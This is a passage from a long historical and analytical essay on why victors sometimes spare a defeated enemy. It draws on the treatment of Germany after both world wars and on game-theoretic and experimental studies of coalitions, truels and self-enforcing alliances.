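Lack of enforcement best explains how Germany became able to fight again, while resentment and the Depression help to explain why its government wanted to. A harsher treaty would have needed even more enforcement. A milder one might have helped the Weimar governments, but keeping the peace would still have depended on Hitler, or someone like him, never taking power. The terms imposed on France in 1815 also ended early, but by then France had rejoined the other powers and its government did not want another war.

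Germany did not even work as a barrier against Russia. Wilson had seen in 1919 that nothing in the treaty stopped the two countries from working together. In April 1922 they made their own agreement at Rapallo, both isolated by the peace settlement, and the German army was soon testing tanks and aircraft in Russia, far from Allied inspectors. In August 1939 Hitler and Stalin agreed to divide Poland between them.

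### A country of farms

In January 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender, so that no German could later claim, as some had after 1918, that the army had not lost. Nobody in authority in London or Washington proposed stopping early to keep Hitler's Germany as a check on Stalin. Such an offer would also have risked a separate peace between Stalin and Hitler, which Britain feared most because the Red Army was doing most of the fighting on land.

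The dispute was about what to do with Germany after the war. In the summer of 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the American Treasury secretary, drew up a plan to divide Germany, strip the Ruhr of its industry and give some border regions to its neighbours. He took it to a conference in Quebec that September. Churchill was appalled at first and said England would be chained to a dead body. But his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, pointed out that British exporters could take over Germany's markets. Churchill also wanted about $6.5 billion in further American aid, and when Roosevelt was slow to sign the aid agreement, he asked whether he was supposed to beg like Fala, the President's dog. On 15 September the two leaders initialled a statement that looked forward to a Germany "primarily agricultural and pastoral in its character."

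Morgenthau later denied that the aid was given in exchange for Churchill's consent, and the two decisions may have been separate. Either way, Britain could not easily resist American wishes while it was asking for American money. Trade also gave Britain the opposite motive from the one it had in 1919, since the British now hoped to take over Germany's export customers.

Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, argued with Churchill about the Morgenthau Plan at Quebec, and the American secretaries of state and war both opposed it. Newspapers reported it within ten days, German propaganda exploited it, and Roosevelt backed away. The first orders to the American occupation forces still reflected some of its thinking, and barred them from taking steps to rebuild the German economy. Washington replaced those orders in July 1947.

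### Alanbrooke's diary

Some British officers had been considering the opposite approach. On 27 July 1944, seven weeks before Quebec, Field Marshal Sir Alan Brooke, later Lord Alanbrooke, the head of the British army, discussed the future of Europe with the war minister. According to his diary, they considered whether the Allies should break Germany up or gradually turn it into an ally against a Russian threat twenty years away. Brooke preferred to make it an ally. He wrote that Russia had replaced Germany as the dominating power in Europe, so Britain should build Germany up little by little and bring it into a federation of western Europe. This had to be done "under the cloak of a holy alliance" between Britain, Russia and America.

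The entry is much clearer evidence of the motive than Castlereagh's one clause about Russia in 1815, but it does not establish that the motive shaped British policy. Alanbrooke was a soldier without power over foreign affairs, and his prime minister agreed to the Morgenthau Plan less than two months later.

The military planners shared his fear of the Soviet Union but disagreed with him about keeping Germany whole. By September the Chiefs of Staff favoured dividing it, partly because the western pieces would then be easier to bring in against the Soviets. The planners' papers alarmed Eden and the Foreign Office, who thought that such talk would reach Moscow and help create the hostility the planners wanted to guard against, and who got the most explicit discussion confined to a small circle.

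The stronger ally's reaction mattered a great deal, because Britain was no longer pivotal. That summer the Red Army destroyed the German army group defending Belorussia, and Britain could not have stopped its advance by slowing down in France. In May 1945 Churchill had his planners examine Operation Unthinkable, a surprise attack on Soviet forces. The plan assumed the help of up to ten rearmed German divisions. The planners warned that the attack would probably lead to a long and very costly war, and the Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea.

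At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt told Churchill and Stalin that he did not expect to keep American troops in Europe for much more than two years. Churchill argued hard for giving France its own zone of occupation in Germany, because Britain did not want to face, without a strong partner on the continent, either Russia or a revived Germany.

### Rebuilding the western half

Fear of Russia entered official British policy in 1946. In May, Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary of the new Labour government, told the Cabinet that Russia was now at least as dangerous as a revived Germany, and that the worst outcome would be a revived Germany in league with Russia or under its control. He was in effect describing another Rapallo. By then American forces in Europe had fallen from about three million to fewer than 400,000.

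Britain also had a financial reason to revive German industry, regardless of what anyone thought about Stalin. The British zone, which included the Ruhr, could not feed itself, and Britain was spending about £80 million a year on it. In July 1946 the government rationed bread at home, which it had not done during the war. If German industry recovered, the Germans could pay for their own food. The Americans had similar costs, and the two countries merged their zones in January 1947.

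The Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, while the western powers were turning their zones into a state. Each side saw the other's measures as the threat, much as the Foreign Office had feared in 1944. When the Federal Republic of Germany was founded in May 1949, it had no army, and its neighbours did not want it to have one.

The Korean War won the Americans over to German rearmament before their allies. North Korea attacked the South in June 1950, and that September Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told his startled British and French colleagues that he wanted German divisions in the defence of western Europe. The United States, the strongest member of the alliance, insisted on rearming the former enemy, while Britain had reservations about the timing and France was horrified.

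France instead proposed a European army with small German units inside it, so that Germany would have soldiers but no army of its own. Six countries signed a treaty to create this army in May 1952. The French parliament hesitated for two years, then rejected the treaty in August 1954 by 319 votes to 264. France's position was pivotal because West Germany could not join NATO, the western alliance, without the consent of every member.

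Eden solved the problem that autumn. He promised to keep four British divisions and a tactical air force on the continent for as long as most of Britain's western European allies wanted them there. West Germany agreed not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory and to put its future army under NATO command. The French parliament narrowly accepted these terms in December. The promise France received in 1919 had depended on a vote in another country's parliament, but this time British and American soldiers were already in Germany, and withdrawing them would be much more conspicuous than failing to ratify a treaty.

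West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, ten years after the German surrender, and began to raise an army that eventually had twelve divisions. It became the counterweight that Alanbrooke had imagined, and it did not turn on its neighbours. But the Allies had first destroyed Germany's government and armed forces, occupied the whole country, and chosen which half to rebuild, so they had not spared the enemy they fought. Foreign troops stayed for decades, whereas the occupation that followed the first war ended in eleven years. The Soviet Union had meanwhile built its own German state in the east, and it gave that state an army in 1956.

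## Models of survival among several powers

The statesmen of 1815 and 1919 argued case by case about how much of a defeated enemy to leave intact. From the 1950s, political scientists looked for a general answer, and in particular for a reason why a state that could destroy another would choose not to.

Morton Kaplan's *System and Process in International Politics* (1957) was one of the first attempts at such a model. It described a world of several roughly equal powers, like Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and gave six rules for keeping it going. States should try to grow stronger, but negotiate rather than fight. They should fight rather than miss a chance to grow stronger. They should stop fighting rather than eliminate an "essential" state. They should oppose anyone who threatens to dominate the rest. They should restrain states that want to set up a higher authority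 over all of them. They should accept defeated essential states as partners again, or promote a lesser state to fill the gap.

The victors followed the last rule with France in 1818. But Kaplan did not explain why a state would obey the third rule when the second is to take whatever it can. In *Theoretical systems and political realities*, his 1958 review of the book, the economist Kenneth Boulding complained that Kaplan never said how states come to accept such rules or how a state becomes essential. He remarked that eighteenth-century Poland "clearly did not make the club"; its neighbours had divided it between them by 1795.

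Kaplan believed that the balance-of-power system needed at least five essential states, but in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* (1961) he admitted that "no game model yet exists from which the conclusion can be derived." The computers of the day could not work out the best strategy for every possible division of the spoils. He and two colleagues had designed a table game so that human players could search for good strategies instead, but they had not yet used it systematically. He also saw that there might be no best strategy, in which case the balance had lasted because statesmen misunderstood their own interests or had scruples about pressing an advantage.

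### Riker's worthless coalition

William Riker studied Shapley and Shubik's 1954 paper on voting power, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024). In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), he proposed the size principle, which holds that people who know what they are doing build coalitions just large enough to be sure of winning, because the prize is fixed and every unnecessary member reduces the others' shares.

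Riker assumed a zero-sum contest, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. A coalition is then worth whatever it can take from the people outside it. In the extreme case, a coalition of everyone is worth zero because there is nobody left to take from.

Total victory in a war creates a coalition of this kind by removing the losers. In a passage that Davis quotes, Riker supposed that the victors would keep thinking in zero-sum terms for some time, reject a coalition of the whole and "begin to squabble among themselves." He looked for this in the diplomacy after the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars, and concluded that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory." The quarrels at Vienna, over Versailles and at the start of the Cold War seem to support his conclusion.

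Of the three, though, Davis accepted only the break after 1945 as a clear case, and Riker's theory does not explain who ended up on which side of it. Davis points out that Churchill moved towards the United States, the stronger of his two partners, to balance the Soviet Union, and that Britain gave up its empire in exchange for the connection. A state that feared only strength would have sided with the Soviet Union against the United States. Churchill evidently cared more about where the Red Army was and what Stalin meant to do with it.

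Game theorists had doubts about the proof as well. In *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, Damiani (2026) found the letter in which Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, advised Princeton's press to reject the manuscript because its outline of the subject was "full of misunderstandings and gaps." Shubik, who refereed it for Yale, recommended publication but thought Riker relied too heavily on the zero-sum assumption. Robert Butterworth later attacked the size principle with a five-player game. In *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, Shepsle (1974) replied that Butterworth's analysis left something out, and that the principle does well under at least one reasonable theory of how such games end.

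Shubik's objection matters most for victors. Former allies can gain together by trading and avoiding another war, which makes a coalition of everyone worth keeping. Riker's argument holds only while the victors believe that every gain is somebody's loss, as Russia and Austria roughly did over Poland in 1814. The western allies believed this much less after 1945.

Even so, the size principle can explain how a weaker ally is wanted one year and no longer needed the next. Among the powers Three, Four and Five, the smallest winning total is 7, so Three and Four should combine against Five. The weakest power gets into the coalition because it asks for less in return. Riker also argued that people who are unsure how much strength they need will recruit more than the minimum, and war creates that kind of uncertainty. Small allies are therefore welcome during the fighting, but once it ends the survivors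 can see which of them were unnecessary.

### Which states are essential

Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose answered Boulding in *The Balance of Power* (1989). They called a state essential if it could turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Whether a state is essential depends only on the distribution of strength.

These models make strict assumptions. Total resources are fixed, and states can transfer any amount to one another. A coalition with more than half the total is certain to defeat the rest without losing any resources. Every state knows the strength of the others. Each puts its own survival first and then wants as many resources as it can get. Under these conditions, a system in which every state is essential does not lose any of them, but an inessential state has no such protection.

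The example of Three, Four and Five shows why. Suppose Three and Four plan to divide Five. Three can't let Four gain more than 2 units from the war, because Four would then have more than half of the total strength. Five can offer Four those 2 units immediately, without a battle. If Four accepts, the strengths become 3, 6 and 3, and Three loses its partner.

The three states are now deadlocked. If the state with 6 attacks one of the others, the remaining one has to help the victim, since any gain would take the attacker past half of the total. The two small states together have 6, which is enough to hold out but not to win. Kaplan's third rule therefore follows from self-interest, since neither attacker can safely let the other eliminate the state they are attacking.

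This is entirely the weaker ally's reasoning, and Five survives because of it. But Three does not do especially well. Its partner, Four, took a bribe from the enemy without consulting Three and is now twice its size. The peace also depends on Four having exactly half of the total. One good harvest would take Four past 6, and it could then conquer the other two.

An inessential state can be in trouble even when no neighbour is dangerously strong. If four states have strengths of 1, 4, 4 and 4, a side needs more than 6.5 for a majority. Any two of the large states have 8 without the smallest, and a single large state has only 5 with it, so the smallest state never makes a difference. The other three can divide it equally without frightening each other, much as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland. The same small state would be essential if its neighbours had strengths of 2, 4 and 5,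 because it could give the 2 and the 4 a majority against the 5.

Real states are safer than the theorem implies. Luxembourg can't have been pivotal in many European wars, yet it still exists. Conquest uses up resources, neighbours are often indifferent, and a great power's guarantee sometimes protects a weaker state. The theorem is better at showing when a state can rely on its rivals to check each other than at predicting which states will disappear.

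Harrison Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) examines how the number of states affects stability. In his model, wars take time and a state can change sides during a war, so no state has to rely on an ally's promise. He showed that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, meaning that no state is eliminated, and that for each number some distribution of strength is also peaceful. He found a sense in which three is the most stable number. Kaplan had wanted at least five, as a margin of safety, and Waltz preferred two.

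Three-state systems are more stable than Kaplan expected because eliminating one state endangers the others. If only two states remain, the stronger can conquer the weaker unless they are exactly equal, so the weaker has a strong reason to end the war before the third state is eliminated. When four states become three, all three may still be safe, so they have less reason to prevent the elimination. In a system with more states, a weaker ally therefore has less reason to save the common enemy, but its partners also have less reason to save that ally.

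### A duel with three people

In all of these models the stronger side is certain to win. Shubik had included a game with an element of chance in a 1954 collection he edited, under the title "Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?" Three people fight a duel with pistols, which game theorists now call a truel. In one well-known version, A hits the target one time in three, B two times in three, and C every time. The survivors take turns firing in that order until one is left. Each wants only to be the last survivor, and each may aim at either opponent or deliberately miss.

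The two-person duels have to be solved first. Suppose only A and B are left and A is to fire, and let *x* be A's chance of surviving. A hits and wins immediately with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 A misses, and B then misses with probability 1/3, which puts A back at the start. So *x* = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3)*x*, which gives *x* = 3/7. If B fires first, A has to survive that shot before getting the same chance, so A's chance is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7. Against C, A gets at most one shot, so A's chance is 1/3 when firing first and zero when firing second.

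When all three are alive, C will shoot at B, because C would rather face A, who hits one time in three, than B, who hits two times in three. B knows this and has to shoot at C, so neither B nor C shoots at A. A has three choices.

- **Miss on purpose.** B fires at C and hits with probability 2/3, leaving A to fire first against B, with a chance of 3/7. With probability 1/3 B misses, C kills B, and A gets one shot at C. A's total is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40 per cent.
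- **Aim at C, the best shot.** If A hits, B fires next, and A's chance is 1/7. If A misses, the position is the same as after a deliberate miss. The total is 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, about 31 per cent.
- **Aim at B.** If A hits, C kills A. If A misses, the chance is again 25/63. The total is 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, about 26 per cent.

A, the worst shot, should miss on purpose. A then has the best chance of surviving, at 25/63, compared with 24/63 for B and 14/63 for C, who never misses.

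This does not prove that the weak should keep the strong alive, though people sometimes read it that way. A wants B and C to fight, and expects one of them to be dead before the next turn. By missing, A gains the first shot in the duel that follows. A also has no allies. B does not resent A's wasted bullet and could not safely punish it, because C is about to fire. Hiero and Schwarzenberg, by contrast, had partners who could take offence at their holding back.

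The result also depends heavily on the rules. If all three fire at the same moment, B and C presumably still shoot at each other. C is certain to kill B, so A survives only if somebody hits C in that first round. A should no longer miss on purpose, because firing at C raises A's chance of survival from 2/3 to 7/9.

Missing on purpose can also be a mistake when the two weaker marksmen are less accurate. Suppose A hits one time in ten, B one time in five, and C always. If A misses on purpose, B will probably miss too, C will kill B, and A will have one shot at C. A survives about 15.1 per cent of the time by missing on purpose and about 16.5 per cent by shooting at C. Waiting helps only when someone else is likely to eliminate the strongest opponent.

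If nobody has to keep shooting, all three can hold their fire and live. Anyone who fires first gives up certain survival for a gamble. Even C, after killing B, would have to face A's shot. The peace lasts only while each expects the others to hold their fire.

B and C could also agree to kill A and then put away their pistols. If that agreement is binding, A should fire at C at once, and even then has less than a 5 per cent chance of surviving. If it can't be enforced, B would be foolish to join in, because C would have the next shot once B had killed A. A's safety therefore depends on B being unable to trust C.

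### Students with unequal counters

W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested coalitions among unequal players in *An Experimental Study of Coalitions in the Triad* (1957). Thirty groups of three male students raced counters along a board. Each player drew a weight, and at every throw of the die all three advanced by the number thrown times their own weight, so the heaviest player would win if no one formed a coalition. At any point two players could combine their weights, once they had agreed how to divide the 100-point prize. Each group played 18 games, three with each of six sets of weights.

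With weights of 4, 3 and 2, any pair beats the third player, as with Three, Four and Five. The two weaker players combined in 59 of the 90 games, the strongest player joined a coalition in 29, and nobody combined in the remaining 2. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker players combined in 64 of 90 games. When the strongest player outweighed the other two together, as with 3, 1 and 1 or 4, 2 and 1, there was no point in combining, and in 122 of those 180 games nobody did.

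The size principle predicts the result for 4, 3 and 2, since 3 and 2 make the smallest winning total. But the students may have misread their position. They treated the player with the 4 as a threat, although any two players can win together, so the 4 is worth no more than the 2. Harold Kelley and John Arrowood argued in 1960 that players who met a new set of weights in every game had no time to notice this. They had groups play a simpler game repeatedly with weights of 4, 3 and 2, and the two weakest players teamed up less often as they gained experience.

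Both experiments support the idea that people gang up on whoever looks strongest, at least at first. They provide little evidence about sparing an enemy, because the loser of one game played the next one unharmed. Players therefore never had to consider what a partner would do once the third player was permanently eliminated.

### Help for the losing side

Most of these models have no outsiders, but outsiders are central to Levine and Modica's *Intervention and Peace* (2016). In its model, two societies share a region with no mountains or seas to protect either. In each period one unit of land may change hands. The more land a society holds, the stronger it is and the more likely it is to win the next unit. A lead therefore tends to grow, and an even balance does not last. Sooner or later luck gives one society an advantage, and it goes on to take everything. Its rule can then last a very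 long time, because a rebel starting from nothing hardly ever succeeds.

Levine and Modica support this by counting the years in which one state ruled a whole region. In China this was about 72 per cent of the 2,234 years after 221 BC, in Egypt 87 per cent of some 1,600 years, and in Persia 84 per cent of 1,200. India and post-Roman Europe are the great exceptions, which they attribute to strong neighbours that were hard to reach. England had about 8 per cent of continental Europe's population, was protected by the Channel and repeatedly joined the losing side. Mongolia had less than half a per cent of China's population, too little to have the same effect.

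In the model, outsiders lend a society a fixed amount of strength when its land falls to a certain level, and withdraw it when the society recovers. The level matters more than one might expect. Suppose the region has 11 units and the two societies are equally efficient.

If help comes only when the loser is down to its last unit, it is too late, and the stronger side wins. If it comes at 2 units, it may stop the retreat. But the help ends when the loser gets back to 3, and the stronger side, which still has an overwhelming lead, retakes the unit. The front then moves back and forth between 2 and 3, which Levine and Modica call a cold peace. If the help comes at 4 units, the loser can recover to 5 against 6, where either side may win the next battle. The front then wanders between 4 and 7 in a prolonged war. If the help comes at 5, neither side can get far from the middle, and there is a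 cold peace again.

In this model, moderate support for the weaker side produces the most fighting, while very early support, or late support that is just sufficient, produces less. The best policy for anyone who wants an unsettled rivalry without a long war is therefore to step in before either side has a real lead.

Levine and Modica sorted the main conflicts since 1945 into these types and compared their yearly deaths per 100,000 people. The prolonged wars include Vietnam (170), Syria (380) and Lebanon (400). The cold peaces include Sri Lanka (20) and Korea (8). Low yearly rates can still add up, and they calculate that about 520 people per 100,000 died over 26 years in Sri Lanka, against 250 in a single year of fighting between India and Pakistan after 1947. They conclude that a cold peace does not save many lives compared with letting the stronger side win, though it does protect the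 weak.

The comparison is rough. They chose and classified the cases themselves and took the figures from Wikipedia. Their death rate for Korea, 8 per 100,000 a year, can't be right if it covers the whole period since 1950, as the listed duration of 66 years implies. Even with today's population, that rate would come to about 400,000 deaths, and the war of 1950 to 1953 alone killed two million or more. They list no outside intervention in the war between Iran and Iraq, although several governments armed or financed Iraq. Their example of how leaving a conflict alone can avoid a prolonged war is Rwanda in 1994, where several hundred thousand people, most of them Tutsi, died in about three months. Their evidence that outside help prolongs wars is reasonably good, but their ranking by deaths is much less reliable.

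The speed of collapse after outside help stopped is a more useful finding for a weaker party. South Vietnam, the UNITA rebels in Angola and the communist governments of eastern Europe each lasted about a year or less. The same table gives a collapse time of 0.2 years for the Northern Alliance in Afghanistan, but in that case outsiders had increased their support and it was the Taliban that collapsed.

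The outsider in this model is a country like Britain, which could meddle in a region because it was hard to reach, whereas a weaker ally usually lives inside the region. With more than two societies in the region, Levine and Modica expect the weakest to keep losing land until only two are left, unless different outsiders reliably support the two weakest. They allow that the weakest may also survive if the larger powers are too busy with each other to take its land. The Kurds of northern Iraq held territory in the 1990s partly because Saddam Hussein's forces were occupied with the Shia in the south.

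While the United States was backing the Kurds in Syria, Levine and Modica predicted that the Kurds would eventually lose their land to Syria and Iraq if that support ended. In October 2019 American troops pulled back from part of the Syrian border. Turkey, an American ally not named in the prediction, invaded within days, and the Kurds asked the Syrian army for help.

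## Coalitions without binding promises

Three could safely help Four destroy Five if something forced Four to leave Three alone afterwards. In *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (2007; journal version 2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out what happens when no one can enforce such a promise. The paper is about juntas and politburos, whose members have guns and no court to uphold a deal between them, and allied states are in much the same position.

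As in the example of Three, Four and Five, strengths add up, and any subgroup with more than half of the total can remove everyone else, here with almost no loss to itself. The remaining members divide a prize in proportion to their strength, so each wants the others' combined strength to be as small as possible. Three gets a quarter of the prize if Four and Five both remain, and three sevenths if only Four does. After a removal, the survivors can go on to remove one another. Members cannot transfer strength, so Five cannot give Four part of its own to keep Four from helping to remove it, as it could in the models of essential states.

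### Which coalitions last

A coalition is *winning* within a group if it is stronger than everyone else in the group put together. It is *self-enforcing* if no subgroup is both able and willing to remove the other members. A subgroup is willing only if it would be safe afterwards, so the definition is partly circular. Starting with the smallest coalitions and working up avoids the circularity.

- A single member is always self-enforcing.
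- Two members are not, unless they are exactly equal, because the stronger can remove the weaker.
- Three members are self-enforcing if none of them is stronger than the other two together. A pair could remove the third member, but no pair lasts.
- A larger coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller one that is both winning within it and self-enforcing.

If no smaller coalition is both winning within the starting group and self-enforcing, everybody stays. Otherwise, the qualifying coalition with the least total strength takes over, because each of its members gets a larger share there than in any other qualifying coalition. Let γ(Y) be the total strength of a coalition Y, and φ(X) the coalition that ends up ruling when the group X starts. Then φ(X) is the coalition with the smallest γ among X itself and every smaller coalition Z inside X for which γ(Z) > γ(X) − γ(Z) and φ(Z) =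 Z.

The change happens in a single step, because anyone who expected to be removed in a second round would refuse to take part in the first.

### Four groups

When three players have strengths 3, 4 and 5, the weakest refuses to help the middle one remove the strongest, because the weakest would be removed next. The strongest cannot find a partner either, since whoever joined it would be the weaker of the pair, so all three stay.

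Whether Three refuses depends on its patience, because refusing means giving up three sevenths of the prize for one period to keep a quarter of it in every period. Three refuses as long as it values each period at more than five twelfths, or about 42 per cent, of the one before.

**3, 4, 5 and 10.** The three smaller powers have a combined strength of 12, enough to remove Ten, and they form a lasting trio. Four and Five will hold each other back afterwards, so Three will be safe. Its share also rises from 14 to 25 per cent, so sparing Ten would be a mistake.

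**2, 4, 7 and 10.** The three weaker powers have 13 together and could remove Ten here too. But Two and Four won't help, because Seven outweighs them combined and would then take everything. Instead, Four, Seven and Ten drop Two. Their trio lasts because Ten is weaker than Four and Seven combined.

In the group **3, 4, 5, 10 and 20**, the four smaller powers have 22 together and could remove Twenty. Three, Four and Five would then remove Ten, as in the second group. Ten foresees this and refuses, and the other three have only 12. Twenty wants to remove one of the others and needs the help of only one of them. But once any of the four is gone, the remaining three have at most 19, and Twenty is in sole control. Twenty would then remove its helper too, so nobody helps and all five stay.

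A party benefits from sparing the enemy only if its remaining allies would turn on it once the enemy was gone. The Dutch and the south Germans did not need a strong France in 1815 because they did not expect Britain or Russia to attack them once France was weak. The party with a reason to spare the enemy need not be the weakest. In the group of five it is Ten, the second strongest, because its allies would remove it for being strong.

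The third group shows that rivalry among stronger powers does not always protect a weaker one. Four, Seven and Ten can reach a settlement without Two because their own rivalry is stable. Two would be safe only if its disappearance would upset the balance among the others.

Being pivotal is not enough to protect Two. Two turns a losing side into a winning one when it joins Ten, or when it joins Four and Seven. Its Shapley–Shubik index is one sixth, the same as Four's and Seven's, while Ten's is one half. In the group with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, the members have the same scores in the same order, yet the weakest survives and the strongest is eliminated.

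A member can also survive without being pivotal. In a group of 3, 8, 9 and 10, Three is not pivotal, because any two of the others have a majority without it and none of them has a majority with only Three's help. But Eight and Nine cannot safely remove Ten by themselves, since Nine would then remove Eight. If they include Three, the trio lasts, and it is the weakest trio that does. Three survives because Eight and Nine need it to keep their winnings, even though they could remove Ten without it.

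*Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) gives an example in which a group member gains by becoming weaker. In a group whose members have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 7.5, the three weaker members throw out the strongest. Raising its strength to 11.5 would not save the strongest member, but if it cut its strength to between 4 and 5, it would replace the member with strength 5 in the ruling trio. Fan later extended the model to let members destroy some of their own strength to make their alliances believable.

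### If partners could bind each other

If Three and Four can sign a contract that neither can break, they act as a single power of 7 against 5. They remove Five, and Three's share of the prize rises from 25 to 43 per cent. The contract takes away their only reason for sparing Five.

Voting rights can produce this result without a contract. Acemoglu and colleagues compare their junta with a legislature, where members outside the governing coalition keep their votes. Three and Four form a government there too. Five loses its share of the prize, but Three is safe because Five can still vote with Three if Four tries to govern alone.

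When promises are binding, the ruling coalition is the one with the least total strength that still has a majority, as Riker's size principle predicts. The results are quite different without binding promises.

| Strengths | Who remains without binding promises | Who remains with them |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | all three | 3 and 4 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7 and 10 | 2 and 10 |
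| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | all five | 3, 4, 5 and 10 |
| 3, 8, 9, 10 | 3, 8 and 9 | 8 and 9 |

In the first and fourth rows, the strongest power survives only because its opponents cannot trust one another. In the third, Two goes from being dropped to sharing power with Ten. Ten needs only a little more strength to reach a majority, so it prefers the partner who will take the smallest share. In the last row, binding promises hurt Three, because Eight and Nine no longer need it to keep the peace once they can rely on each other's word. Binding promises therefore help the weakest power only if it is a party to them.

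### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's strength, and small errors in estimating strength can change its results. If the weakest member of the group 2, 4, 7 and 10 had a strength of 3.5 instead of 2, it could join Four and Seven in a lasting trio, and they would remove Ten. An observer unsure whether that member's strength was 2 or 3.5 could not tell whether the weakest or the strongest member was in danger.

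The leaders of the Soviet Union faced this uncertainty after Lenin died in 1924. Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Stalin against Trotsky, whom people regarded as Lenin's heir. Within two years Stalin had broken with them and, with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, expelled them from the party leadership. Trotsky did not intervene. Stalin turned on him next, and by 1930 had turned on Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky too. He eventually had all of them killed except Tomsky, who killed himself first. Polborn and Polborn (2025) use this story to introduce their model in *Power Consolidation*, and remark that few observers in 1924 would have picked Stalin as the strongest. Zinoviev and Kamenev may have been shortsighted, but they may also have thought they were the stronger partners.

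Losses from fighting also matter. In the basic model, Four removes Three because it gains three sevenths of the prize and loses almost nothing in the fight. If Three had enough leverage to make Four lose more than three sevenths of the prize by removing it, the pair would last, and Three could safely help to destroy Five.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that their examples have the same outcomes whether the ruling coalition kills the members it removes or can later readmit them. They also find that a coalition whose members care only about the present ends in one-man rule. With Three, Four and Five, for example, Three and Four remove Five, and then Four removes Three. The economist Gordon Tullock had already written in 1987 that "the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man."

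### A stronger side that can lose

The earlier model's most important assumption is that the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn instead assume that a side with strength *a* beats a side with strength *d* with probability *a*^α / (*a*^α + *d*^α), where α measures how reliably strength decides the outcome. When α is 1, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. As α grows, the stronger side's chance gets closer to the certainty of the earlier model. The winners lose nothing by fighting in this model either, and the losers disappear.

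The formula gives a very different result for 3, 4 and 5. With α at 2, Four and Five together beat Three nine times in ten. Four then has to fight Five, with only a 39 per cent chance of winning. Its chance of taking the whole prize is therefore 35 per cent, slightly better than the 33 per cent it gets in peace. So Four joins Five against Three, even though it expects to fight Five afterwards. Three's mistrust of Four doesn't protect Three, because neither of the others is asking for its help.

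If α is 4, Four no longer wants to join Five, and Three would refuse to join Four, because that would give it a 19 per cent chance of outlasting both rivals, compared with 25 under peace. But Four can attack Five without asking Three first. Three's chance is then 19 per cent if it joins Four, 15 if it stays out and 11 if it joins Five. It therefore joins Four, which wins everything 60 per cent of the time. Four can predict this, so it attacks. A weaker ally may be able to refuse a plan to destroy the common enemy and still have to support the attack once it begins.

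Polborn and Polborn conclude that for most values of α no trio is stable, and that the danger grows as the three become more equal. Stability requires clear differences between all three and a value of α that is neither very low nor very high. Stable power-sharing among near-equals seems to be rare, as Tullock said. Acemoglu and colleagues reply to Tullock that most undemocratic governments are not one-man regimes. Many of these shared regimes, though, may be held together by other things, such as an army or a party that would suffer from a purge.

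Both models leave out much of what weaker allies faced in earlier centuries. In the later one, players weigh a single chance to attack against permanent peace, so they do not have to worry that somebody else will strike tomorrow if they hold back today. That worry would probably make the model's trios even less stable. Destruction on a realistic scale would make them more stable. When α is 2, Four gains so little by joining Five that losing even 2 per cent of the prize in the war would deter it.

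### Dividing a prize in the laboratory

Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, tested the model on 132 undergraduates in Hawaii. In each game, three players with strengths of 20, 35 and 45 had a pot of money to divide, usually $5. One of them proposed a coalition, and its members voted on it. If two players formed a coalition without the third, the stronger of the two could then throw out the weaker and keep everything. The theory predicts that all three will always share. Each student played two practice games and then 12 or 13 paid ones, with new partners every time.

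All three players shared the pot in about 30 per cent of the early games and 40 per cent of the later ones. At least half of the first few games ended with one player taking everything. Over 60 per cent of the groups shared when the final game was worth $50, though only five sessions had a pot that large.

The weakest players understood the danger better than these totals suggest. They proposed a three-way split 60 per cent of the time, and about half of them turned down offers to form a pair. But the players with 35 offered the weakest player a pair 73 per cent of the time. This was their best choice, because enough of the weakest trusted them and accepted to make the offer worth $2.84 on average, against $1.80 for proposing that all three share. The students grew warier with experience, but weaker allies outside the experiment seldom get a dozen attempts.

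Another experiment, *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021), tested whether players avoid a partner who is too strong. Its 240 participants in Wuhan played in groups of four, with one strong player and three weak ones. Each weak player had 4 votes, and the strong player had either 7 or 9. In both cases the strong player needed only one weak partner for a majority, while the weak players could win without the strong one only by all joining together. Some groups had to agree on how to divide the prize when they formed a coalition. Others formed the coalition first and then divided the prize by a vote that required more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. In a coalition with one weak player, a strong player with 9 of the 13 votes could therefore decide the division alone, but one with 7 of the 11 votes could not.

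When the division of the prize was binding from the start, the two extra votes made no significant difference to how often the strong player was in the winning coalition. When the division came later, the player with 9 votes was in it significantly less often than the one with 7, and earned less. In a third version, the players could announce beforehand how they meant to divide the prize, but these promises did not solve the problem for a strong player with 9 votes. The weak players behaved like Four in the group 2, 4, 7 and 10, where Four will not help Seven remove Ten.

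In both experiments the coalition wins automatically. In real wars the allies also have to decide how hard to fight, and the prospect of a quarrel afterwards can affect that decision even if nobody intends to spare the enemy. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, study this with a three-player game where A and B are allies against C. Each player buys effort with their own money, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If C wins, C takes the whole prize. If the allies win, they either split the prize equally or fight each other for it under the same rules.

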